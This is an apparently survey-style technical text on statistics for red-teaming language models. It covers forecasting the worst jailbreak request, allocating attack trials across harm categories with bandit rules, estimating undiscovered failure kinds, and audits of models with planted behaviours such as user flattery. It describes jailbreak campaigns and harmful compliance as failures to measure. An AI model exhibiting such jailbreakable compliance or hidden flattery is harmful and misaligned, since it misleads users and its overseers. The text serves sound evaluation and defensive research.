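*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RARETRAP, a method that applies splitting to the prompts themselves and works on models that outsiders can use only through an interface. It uses a second model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts, then moves step by step towards prompts that cause more extreme behaviour. On ten open-weight models, plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a prompt caused an extremely long answer. Answer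 length gives the method a natural series of thresholds, but a harm judge that gives nearly every refusal the same score would not. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

### Forecasting the worst request

A developer may care more about the most dangerous of the millions of requests users will send than about the average one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, to forecast from a much smaller test how dangerous that request will be.

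They estimate g for every request in the test, keep the ten highest values, and convert each to a score, −log(−log g). For a wide class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line in the extreme tail as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten scores and extend it to higher scores.

Suppose that one test request in 100 has a failure rate above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in requests has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third. One request in 10,000 should then have a rate above 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 above 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. The test contained nothing close to a reliable jailbreak, but a deployment 100 times as large would probably contain a request that works about once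 in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried the method on Claude models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest failure rate among 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which the researchers could compute directly from the model. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method was right in 75% of cases about whether any request would fail more than half the time.

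One of their experiments is an allocation problem. A red team has a fixed amount of compute and can generate attack requests with either of two models, one of which uses more compute per request. It wants to use whichever model will find the single most effective request. Forecasts based on a small trial of both models identified the right one in 63% of 223 settings. Always using the model that was more often the right choice would have been correct in 54%. When the two models' best requests differed more than a hundredfold in effectiveness, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

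The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, but attackers have an incentive to change that distribution. A line fitted to only ten data points is also unstable. Angell and colleagues estimated g with importance sampling, which gave the forecasts better inputs, and 30% of their reworded requests predicted the worst rates among the other 70% well. They split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same original request could appear in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new topics.

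### What access each method needs

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with an altered model | Failure rate on one request | Model parameters |
| Weighted ensemble | Failure rate on one request | Resuming partial answers; internal activations for the best results |
| Splitting in activation space | Share of inputs that trigger an output | Internal activations |
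| Splitting over prompts | Share of prompts that trigger extreme behaviour | Prompts and responses |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Worst failure rate among many requests | Output probabilities, or many responses per request |

A developer can use all five methods on its own model. An outside team testing a closed model can usually use only the last two, and the forecasts require many more queries when the team has to estimate every request's failure rate by repeated sampling. Two teams with the same budget may therefore need different allocations if one has better access to the model.

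### What a better estimator does to the allocation

Neyman's rule needs only the variance of one trial in each category. For a yes-or-no outcome this is p_h(1 − p_h), but a different estimator has a different variance. Writing τ_h for the standard deviation of one trial under whatever method the team uses, the severity-weighted rule becomes

n_h proportional to w_h × s_h × τ_h.

Suppose importance sampling cuts the variance of a bioweapons trial twentyfold. This hypothetical takes the best result Angell and colleagues report for individual requests to small open models and applies it to a whole category. The standard deviation falls by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, so the bioweapons product falls from 1.000 to 0.224, while the other three stay at 0.118, 0.298 and 0.284.

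| Method for bioweapons help | Harassment | Fraud | Cyberattack help | Bioweapons help | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 691 | 1,755 | 1,673 | 5,880 | 0.0170 |
| Better estimator, same allocation | 691 | 1,755 | 1,673 | 5,880 | 0.0113 |
| Better estimator, new allocation | 1,272 | 3,230 | 3,078 | 2,420 | 0.0092 |

*Standard errors are for total expected harm, which is 0.073. Rounding means that some rows do not add up exactly.*

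The share of trials that test for bioweapons help drops from 59% to 24%, and the variance of the total falls by 70%. The variance would fall by more than half even if the team kept the original allocation. The rest of the reduction comes from moving about 3,460 trials to the other categories. Fraud now gets the most trials, although nothing about fraud has changed.

The gain would be smaller if a few requests accounted for most of the failures. If one request in 2,000 fails 20% of the time, the variance can fall at most fivefold. Bioweapons help would then keep 39% of the trials, and the variance of the total would fall by 54%. The gain would also be smaller if weighted trials cost more than ordinary ones. At twice the cost, a twentyfold reduction in variance is equivalent to a tenfold reduction at the ordinary cost. Bioweapons help would then take 31% of the spending, and the total variance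 would fall by 64%. Building and tuning the proposal also uses part of the budget before the first trial.

These methods aren't worth the effort for estimating the overall failure rate without severity weights. Neyman allocation then assigns seven trials to bioweapons help, and a better estimator would free only about five of them for other categories.

A bad proposal does more damage when the team uses its results to divide the budget. The proposal that missed kind B had a smaller variance than the one that covered both kinds, so a team that measured τ_h from its results would conclude that the category needed fewer trials. It would then move budget away from a category whose failure rate it had underestimated. As a partial check, the team can take harmful responses found in other ways and calculate the probability of each under both the original model and the proposal. If a response is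 much more likely under the original model, the proposal is missing that kind of failure, and the team should fix the proposal before relying on the estimate.

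## Bandit methods for finding failures

A team that wants to find failures would like to spend every trial on the category where it gains the most, but it has to learn which category that is as it spends the budget. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler must choose which of several machines to play next without knowing their payout rates. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, but testing another machine uses up a play. In red-teaming, the machines are harm categories and a payout is a failure by the model.

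MC-UCB and TS-Neyman borrow from bandit methods to make an estimate more precise, but the rules below look for failures.

### Three rules for choosing the next trial

Let p̂_h be the share of trials in category h that have failed so far, n_h the number of trials there, t the total number of trials and k the number of categories.

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest rule. It usually picks the category with the highest p̂_h, but with a small probability ε it picks a category at random. The random pick can also land on the leader, so the leader's chance of being chosen is

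1 − ε + ε/k,

and every other category has a chance of ε/k. With four categories and ε = 0.1, these are 92.5% and 2.5%. Once harassment has taken the lead in the example, the rule finds failures at a rate of about 373 per 10,000 trials, compared with 400 if every trial went to harassment.

Bandit researchers call this shortfall regret, which here means the failures a team misses by not always choosing the best category. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) notes that a constant ε guarantees only that regret grows no faster than in proportion to the number of trials. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports that if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of trials. But how fast ε should shrink depends on the gap between the best category and the next best, which the team doesn't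 know.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules add a bonus for uncertainty which, like the safety margin in MC-UCB, shrinks as a category gets more trials. The standard version, UCB1, picks the category with the largest value of

p̂_h + √(2 ln t / n_h).

*Multi-Armed Bandit Strategies for Non-Stationary Reward Distributions and Delayed Feedback Processes* (2019) warns that UCB1 may settle on the best option more slowly than greedy rules do. It is very slow in the example because its bonus allows for outcomes that vary far more than rare failures do. The failure rates for harassment and fraud differ by three percentage points, and at t = 10,000 a category would need about 20,000 trials for its bonus to shrink to that size. With the true failure rates in the formula, UCB1 gives the four categories about 4,480, 2,080, 1,730 and 1,700 trials and finds about 200 failures, compared with 128 for an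 even split.

William Thompson introduced Thompson sampling in 1933, in the first paper on the bandit problem. The method draws a plausible failure rate for each category and runs the next trial in the category with the highest draw. For yes-or-no outcomes, the draws usually come from a beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), whose average is α / (α + β). *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) describes the standard version, in which every category starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each failure then adds 1 to that category's α, and any other outcome adds 1 to its β.

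### A few steps of Thompson sampling

Suppose a team has run 50 trials each in harassment and fraud, and has seen two failures in harassment and none in fraud. The distributions are then Beta(3, 49) for harassment, with an average of 5.8%, and Beta(1, 51) for fraud, with an average of 1.9%. The table shows three more trials with invented draws.

| Trial | Harassment | Fraud | Chance of choosing fraud | Draws (harassment, fraud) | Choice and result |
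|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Beta(3, 49) | Beta(1, 51) | 12.1% | 5.1%, 1.2% | Harassment, no failure |
| 102 | Beta(3, 50) | Beta(1, 51) | 12.5% | 2.4%, 3.1% | Fraud, no failure |
| 103 | Beta(3, 50) | Beta(1, 52) | 12.1% | 6.6%, 0.8% | Harassment, failure |
| 104 | Beta(4, 50) | Beta(1, 52) | 6.1% | | |

A single harassment failure halves fraud's chance of being chosen, while a trial without a failure hardly changes it. Fraud still gets some trials because the team can't yet rule out that its failure rate is higher than harassment's. Its share will keep falling as evidence accumulates, without anyone having to set an exploration rate.

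Thompson sampling also explores more selectively than epsilon-greedy. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example in which Thompson sampling would choose among three options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Testing the second option would be pointless because it has almost no chance of being the best, but epsilon-greedy would test it as often as the third.

In the long run, each inferior category costs Thompson sampling about

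(p* − p_h) × ln n / D_h

failures, where p* is the highest failure rate, n is the total number of trials, and

D_h = p_h × ln(p_h / p*) + (1 − p_h) × ln((1 − p_h) / (1 − p*))

measures how easily trials can tell the two rates apart. For 10,000 trials in the example, the formula gives a total loss of about 36 failures, which leaves roughly 360. That is only a rough guide, because the formula describes very large numbers of trials.

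A team with earlier results can start from those instead of Beta(1, 1). *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) did so when choosing between attack methods, and found that feedback during the test helped most when the earlier results were out of date.

### How the reward changes the allocation

All three rules maximise whatever reward the team defines. If each failure counts as 1, they shift the budget towards harassment, the category with the most failures and the mildest ones.

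If each failure counts by its severity, bioweapons trials are worth the most on average. But failures there are so rare that a bandit method has almost nothing to learn from, and the three rules behave very differently:

- Epsilon-greedy scores bioweapons at zero until it sees a failure there. With ε = 0.1, the category gets about 250 of 10,000 trials, and there is a 98% chance that none of them fails.
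- UCB1 needs rewards between 0 and 1, so the team has to divide every severity weight by 10,000. The bonus is then far larger than any category's average reward, and the trials are divided almost evenly.
- Thompson sampling multiplies each drawn failure rate by the severity weight. After 1,000 bioweapons trials without a failure, the average draw is still about 0.1%, which is worth 10 after weighting. Bioweapons gets roughly four-fifths of the budget even if no failure ever appears there.

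These allocations come from the exploration rate, the size of the bonus and the starting distribution, not from anything the team has learned about bioweapons. When the most severe failures are also the rarest, a bandit method therefore can't replace a deliberate decision about how many trials their category should get. Bandit trials also tend to give biased failure rates, because a category that by chance shows few failures early on gets fewer later trials to correct the estimate.

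### Severity-weighted testing of an airline agent

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested severity-weighted rewards where failures are common. It used 70 scenarios from τ-bench, a public test of AI agents. In each scenario, an agent handles airline bookings for a simulated customer. A trial is one complete conversation, and it counts as a failure, meaning a mistake rather than deliberate misuse, if the agent's actions or the final state of the booking system differ from the correct ones.

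Each scenario has a fixed impact score. It is 5 if the task involves an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a booking and requires payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 if the agent only looks up information. The reward for a trial is the impact score if the agent fails and zero otherwise.

The researchers had 824 recorded trials with GPT-4o, between 6 and 17 per scenario. They shuffled the recordings 30 times and used each allocation rule to choose which scenario to replay next. They compared the results with those of an oracle, which is given every outcome in advance and picks the highest-scoring failures. The table shows the impact-weighted failures that each rule found, as a percentage of the oracle's total.

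| Rule | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Failure rate only | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Impact × failure rate | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Contextual Thompson sampling | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

The second and third rules are epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. Contextual Thompson sampling also uses features of each scenario, such as whether it involves a payment, to predict the failure rates of untested scenarios. Each prediction counts as much as two real trials.

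Most of the improvement at 50 trials comes from using feedback and impact scores at all. A simple rule that multiplies impact by the measured failure rate, which takes one line of code, reached 82%. The contextual version scored four points higher, a statistically clear difference. At 100 trials the simple rule was slightly ahead, but chance could explain the gap. At 300 trials both Thompson methods were well ahead, probably because the simple rule was still making a tenth of its choices at random.

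The number of failures can be calculated from the paper's cost figures. In 50 trials, uniform allocation found about 22 failures with an average impact of 2.9, while the failure-rate rule found about 42 with an average impact of 4.0. Adding impact to that rule's reward left the count at about 42 but raised the average impact to 4.9.

A scenario that fails repeatedly is counted each time, which accounts for much of the advantage over uniform allocation. Uniform allocation tries every scenario once before it repeats any, so its 22 failures all came from different scenarios. Contextual Thompson sampling found about 44 failures, nearly all with the top impact score. Judging by the oracle's totals, the recordings contain at most 85 such failures. Every scenario has at least six recordings, so at most about 14 scenarios can have the top score and fail every time, and most of the 44 failures are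 almost certainly repeats.

Repeats help show that a failure is reliable, but a developer who has seen an agent cancel the wrong booking learns little from watching it happen five more times. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied ones. Some of the gain is still real, because uniform allocation spent 34% of its trials on scenarios that never failed in any recording, compared with 2.8% for contextual Thompson sampling.

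Nearly half of the trials failed under uniform allocation, so every rule got useful feedback within a few trials. The experiment provides little evidence about categories that fail at most once in a thousand trials.

### Allocating conversations across malware categories

Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, used bandit methods to divide trials among harm categories. They built an automated red-teaming system for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition in which some teams attacked AI coding assistants and others defended them. The system's category planner chose which of ten kinds of malicious software to request in each conversation. They tried four planners on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including a round-robin planner, which takes the categories in turn.

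| Planner | Success rate | Smallest and largest category share | Conversations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 84% | 8.9%–10.3% | 126 |
| UCB | 85% | 8.7%–11.6% | 138 |
| Thompson sampling | 86.5% | 3.3%–26.8% | 153 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 87.5% | 2.4%–24.2% | 124 |

*The number of conversations is the total that best fits the published category shares.*

Horal and colleagues chose epsilon-greedy for the competition because it had the highest success rate. But its lead over round-robin, which takes the categories in turn, is only 3.5 percentage points, and with about 125 conversations per planner the standard error of that difference is 4.4 points. The success rates look like fractions of 200, perhaps because they include conversations that did not use the category planner. Even with 200 conversations per planner, the standard error is 3.5 points, equal to the lead. Each planner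 would need about 800 conversations for that lead to be twice its standard error. The results therefore don't show that any planner was better than round-robin.

The allocations also suggest that chance partly determined the adaptive planners' choices. Epsilon-greedy gave its largest share, 24.2%, to worms and 11.3% to ransomware, while Thompson sampling gave 10.5% to worms and 26.8% to ransomware. If one category had been much easier than the rest, both planners should have favoured it. Even round-robin succeeded in 84% of conversations, which left little room for improvement.

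The UCB planner divided its conversations almost evenly because its bonus was too large. Horal and colleagues used

p̂_h + 2√(ln t / n_h).

With 138 conversations in total and 14 in one category, the bonus is about 1.2, which is above the maximum possible success rate of 1. The actual bonuses were even larger because the planner kept separate records for each attack method, which left fewer results per category.

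Bandit methods did help the same team when the options differed more. In a separate test, the system chose among seven attack methods instead of harm categories, with 200 conversations for each selection rule. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, round-robin succeeded 29% of the time, epsilon-greedy 57%, UCB 65.5% and Thompson sampling 70.5%. The 41.5-point gap between round-robin and Thompson sampling is about nine times its standard error. A team can expect a similar benefit across harm categories only if the categories' failure rates differ widely and failures are common enough to show up early.

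### The chance of finding something new

Rewarding new kinds of failure avoids the problem of repeats. The team first has to decide when two failures are of the same kind, which could mean that they have the same cause or that one fix would prevent both. New kinds get harder to find as testing continues, because the common ones turn up first and later trials mostly repeat them.

To measure how far this has gone, the team can use the estimate that Böhme suggests for the remaining risk, which is known as the Good–Turing estimate. With f₁ as the number of kinds seen exactly once in n trials, the chance that the next trial shows a new kind is about

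f₁ / n.

Irving John Good published the Good–Turing estimator in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his work with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park.

To see why the estimate f₁ / n works, suppose one kind of failure occurs with probability q in each trial. The chance of seeing it exactly once in n trials is n × q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, so its average contribution to the estimate is q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that it stays hidden for n trials and then appears in the next one is q × (1 − q)ⁿ, which is the average contribution multiplied by 1 − q. For a rare failure, that factor is close to 1. Summed over all kinds, these differences make the estimate slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n, and the team doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how common they are.

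*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) checked this with 20 simulated software bugs, all equally common. After 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true chance of a new bug was 27.7%. After 50 reports, the figures were 8.1% and 7.7%. The estimate is an upper bound only on average, and it was below the true value in nearly half of the simulated samples of 25 reports.

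In ecology, the estimate gives the share of animals in a forest that belong to species nobody has recorded yet. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and each test input as an animal caught. In one example, an automated testing tool fed random inputs to a widely used image-processing library for a week. The species were the different paths an input can take through the program's code.

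After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about 447 / 63,600,000, or one in 142,000. At the tool's speed, that meant about one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the chance had fallen to one in 1.3 million, or about one new path every 15 minutes.

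A tester who looked only at the time since the last discovery would have drawn the opposite conclusion. At 12 hours, the tool had found nothing new for 18 minutes, so it might have seemed finished. At 24 hours, it had found a new path 31 seconds earlier, so it might have seemed to be still making good progress, but the next six days of testing raised the estimated share of paths found by only about two percentage points.

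In Böhme's tests on six programs, which took 8.2 months of computing time, the estimate was reasonably accurate. Predictions of future progress were less reliable when the tool changed what it was doing. After ten minutes of testing the image library, Böhme's method predicted that the tests would cover 71.7% of the program's statements after five more minutes. They covered 83.3%, because the tool had found a way into new parts of the program. A red team could see a similar jump if a tester found a new approach to a category that had seemed exhausted.

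### Moving trials away from repeats

Böhme criticises Google's large software-testing service for giving every project about the same amount of time. Some projects yield nothing new after a few hours, while others produce discoveries for days. An even split across harm categories can waste trials in the same way.

Suppose the team in the example has run 1,000 trials in each category and has 6,000 left. The failure counts below are close to what the true rates would produce, and the kinds of failure are invented.

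| Category | Failures | Kinds of failure | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next trial shows a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 40 | 8 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Fraud | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Cyberattack help | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Bioweapons help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The next harassment trial is four times as likely to fail as the next fraud trial, but only a fifth as likely to reveal a new kind of failure. The team should therefore run its next trials on harassment if it counts raw failures, or on fraud if it counts new kinds.

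The team can also estimate how many new kinds a larger block of trials would find. In a formula that Böhme takes from ecology, f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice and f₀ = f₁² / (2f₂) is an estimate of the number still unseen. The expected number of new kinds in m more trials is then

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n × f₀ + f₁))ᵐ].

If one kind of fraud failure and one kind of harassment failure have each appeared exactly twice, f₀ is 12.5 for fraud and 0.5 for harassment. Another 1,000 trials would then find about 4.1 new kinds of failure in fraud or 0.4 in harassment. At the current rate of 0.5%, 1,000 fraud trials would find five new kinds, but the rate falls as the team makes discoveries. All these figures are rough because the counts are so small, and one more fraud kind seen twice would halve f₀ for fraud.

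The zero for bioweapons is the familiar problem of a category without failures. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, deal with it in an algorithm called Good-UCB, which adds an exploration bonus to the Good–Turing estimate. They designed it for power-grid operators who have several ways of generating possible accidents to simulate and want to find as many different dangerous ones as possible in a few minutes. At each step, the algorithm picks the source with the largest value of

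f₁ / n_h + C × √(ln(4t) / n_h),

where C controls the size of the bonus. When a source yields only repeats, its f₁ falls and the algorithm moves on to another.

The choice of C matters a lot when failures are rare. Bubeck and colleagues used C = 0.5 in one of their simulations. In the red-teaming example, that would add about 4.9 percentage points to every category's score and split the trials almost evenly. They tried C = 0.02 in a harder test, and they suggest smaller values when little remains to be found. With C = 0.02, the bonus is about 0.2 points, so the scores are 0.3%, 0.7%, 0.3% and 0.2%. Fraud gets the next trials, and the other categories get trials as its score falls.

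Mistakes matter less here than in an ordinary bandit problem, because failures missed in a neglected category can still be found later. In the long run any sensible rule finds nearly all of them, so the advantage of a better rule is speed. One of the simulations had seven sources in which the share of dangerous items ranged from 51.2% down to 0.8%, halving each time. For very large sources with these shares, the paper's formulas imply that an even split needs twice as many trials as the best strategy to bring the undiscovered share below 0.8% in every source. Good-UCB matches the best strategy in that limit. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker for small budgets. With four categories and 10,000 trials, the general bound on how far Good-UCB can fall short of the ideal strategy is over 10,000 items, which exceeds the number of trials and so guarantees nothing.

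The analysis also assumes that no dangerous item appears in more than one source. Harm categories can overlap, since one weakness in a model's safety training might cause both fraud and cyberattack failures. The algorithm partly allows for this by counting a kind of failure as seen once only if it has appeared exactly once across all categories.

### How quickly new kinds run out

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the discovery of new kinds of failure slows down, using about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents. A language model identified and described the failures, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds. They then drew sessions at random and tracked the chance that the next one would show a new kind.

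This chance started at about 15%, the overall failure rate, because every failure is new at first. After about 3,000 sessions it was still only a little below 10%, because there were so many rare kinds of failure that a large share of failures were still new. Repeats may therefore be less of a problem for complex agents than in the airline experiment, where one scenario could fail repeatedly in the same way.

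What the bandit rewards depends on how finely the team divides failures into kinds. If the team treats every failure as unique, f₁ / n equals the failure rate, and rewarding new kinds is the same as rewarding raw failures. If it treats each category as a single kind, the bandit rewards only the first failure in each category, so the goal becomes finding at least one failure in as many categories as possible. Li and colleagues suggest a practical definition in between, which counts a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not have prevented it.

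The Good–Turing estimate also ignores severity. Li and colleagues point out that a very unlikely failure can do enormous damage and that no amount of sampling can rule it out. A team can at least multiply each category's chance of a new kind of failure by the category's severity weight. In the example, that gives 0.001 for harassment, 0.05 for fraud and 0.1 for cyberattack help, so the next trial would go to cyberattack help based on a single failure. Bioweapons help still scores zero, so it would get trials only through a bonus or a minimum quota.

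## Testing whether a category's failure rate is below a limit

A team testing whether a failure rate is below a limit hopes to find no failures, even though that result gives the developer nothing to fix. The strength of that result as evidence depends mainly on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

If a category's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

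n × p ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. The bound is about 0.57% after 520 trials and about 0.03% after 10,000. If the true rate were above the bound, a test would find no failures less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability would also depend on what the team knew beforehand.

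When the team has a limit ℓ and accepts a chance α of a false all-clear, it needs at least

n = ln α / ln(1 − ℓ)

trials, all without a failure. With α = 5%, the formula gives the earlier figures of 2,995 trials for a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000, while a limit of 1 in 100 takes only 299.

With these minimum numbers of trials, an acceptable model can easily fail the check. A model with failure rate p produces no failures with probability of about α^(p/ℓ), which is 22% for a model at half the limit and 74% for a model at a tenth of it. Allowing a few failures makes acceptable models more likely to pass but takes more trials, as the table shows for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

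| Failures allowed | Trials (approximate) | Chance of passing at half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |

The team has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it starts over with new trials after a failure and counts only the second attempt, the chance of wrongly concluding that the failure rate is below the limit rises from 5% to almost 10%.

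### How far a clean result shifts the odds

The upper bound doesn't tell the team how much more likely the model is to be acceptable. For that, the team compares an unacceptable rate p_u with an acceptable rate p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ ≈ exp(−n × (p_u − p_s)),

and the odds that the model is unacceptable are multiplied by Λ. Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable rate half as high. Λ is then 0.77, so a team that started at even odds would lower its probability that the model is unacceptable from 50% to 44%. Cutting the odds tenfold would take 4,602 prompts.

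The threshold for Λ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let L be how many times worse it is to release an unacceptable model than to delay release unnecessarily, and let O be the odds, before testing, that the model is unacceptable. Release is worthwhile if Λ is at most 1 / (L × O). With L = 100 and even odds (O = 1), the threshold is 0.01, which takes 9,204 clean trials to reach for an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000. If other evidence already indicates that the model is ten times as likely to be acceptable as unacceptable, the threshold is 0.1 and half as many trials are enough.

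Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as a single failure. That figure is correct, but both results favour the acceptable model, because an unacceptable model would produce about five failures in that test and an acceptable one between two and three. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by 1.54 and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

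### Eight public test suites

Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to test a limit of 1 in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT 73% of the time, all 520 in AdvBench 59% of the time, and all 2,100 in the largest suite 12% of the time.

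Comparing two models takes more prompts than checking one against a limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a team needs about 3,700 prompts per model. The eight suites' chances of detecting this fall ranged from 15% to 59%.

Kaur assumed these failure rates, so the audit concerns only the size of the suites. Two of them don't try to elicit harmful answers. The largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test, and the smallest, XSTest, uses harmless prompts to measure needless refusals. The audit also treats each suite as a test of one category, which overstates how much the suite can show about any category. If 520 prompts cover ten categories evenly, each category gets 52, and finding no failures in a category only shows that its failure rate is below 5.6%.

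### Clustered prompts and effective sample size

All these numbers assume independent trials. When trials come in clusters, such as several responses to one prompt or several prompts from one template, the usual correction gives an effective sample size of

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

Here m is the number of trials per cluster, and ρ is the correlation within a cluster, which is 0 for independent trials and 1 if all trials in a cluster have the same outcome.

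In the earlier case, one bioweapons request in 2,000 fails 20% of the time and the rest never fail, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and ρ is 0.2. If the team draws 400 requests and samples 25 responses to each, its 10,000 trials are equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones. The team then has an 82% chance of seeing no failures, compared with 37% if it samples one response to each of 10,000 different requests.

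More repetition soon stops helping, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ, the correlation within clusters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this for models acting as judges and found that, on one test set, ten judgements of the same item gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

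*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models with five prompts per risk category and up to 100 responses to each prompt. Repeated sampling shows how reliably a model handles those five prompts. But if ρ, the correlation between responses to the same prompt, were 0.5, the 500 responses would give no more information about the category's failure rate than ten independent trials.

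Different prompts can also be near-duplicates. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped attack prompts by meaning and found that standard methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the upper end, testing whether a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take almost 17,000 prompts instead of 2,995. The problem can be worse when a few templates generate the whole test. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance knowledge, answers to questions built from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9. The test therefore provided only as much information as about 130 independent questions, and its margin of error was 7.5 percentage points instead of 1.2.

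Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. The card supports a failure rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%, but it doesn't give the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. In nine such documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none with a measure of clustering.

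### Procedures that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A team can also get more evidence from each trial. Let q₁ be the chance that one run of a testing procedure produces a failure in an unacceptable model, and q₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. A clean result from n independent runs then has the likelihood ratio

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

For the campaign described earlier, with q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10%, one unsuccessful run cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable ninefold. At the rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 used above, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to cut the odds as much. If q₀ is 85%, five unsuccessful campaigns cut the odds only 7.6-fold, less than one campaign does when q₀ is 10%. These rates are invented, and a real team has to measure them. The campaigns also have to be independent, so each must use a different tester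 or random seed and carry nothing over from earlier ones.

To measure q₁, the team needs a positive control, which is a model it knows to be unsafe in the relevant way. Developers often build such models, but according to Kaur they almost never publish how often their tests catch them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with planted behaviours, such as flattering users, and had an automated auditor look for them. The auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

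If the auditor never raises false alarms and its runs are independent, seven unsuccessful runs at the lower rate would bring the chance of missing a planted behaviour below 5%, and four would be enough at the higher rate. The number of runs needed depends just as much on the choice of control. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, so the team would need five runs with the easiest type and twelve with the hardest.

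Repeating the same procedure may not help, because it tends to miss the same behaviours each time. On one type of model, the auditor found a particular behaviour in only one of 16 runs. At that rate, 12 runs would all miss it 46% of the time. Some of the additional tools raised the success rate on the same behaviour to 15 in 16, so changing the procedure helped far more than repeating it would have.

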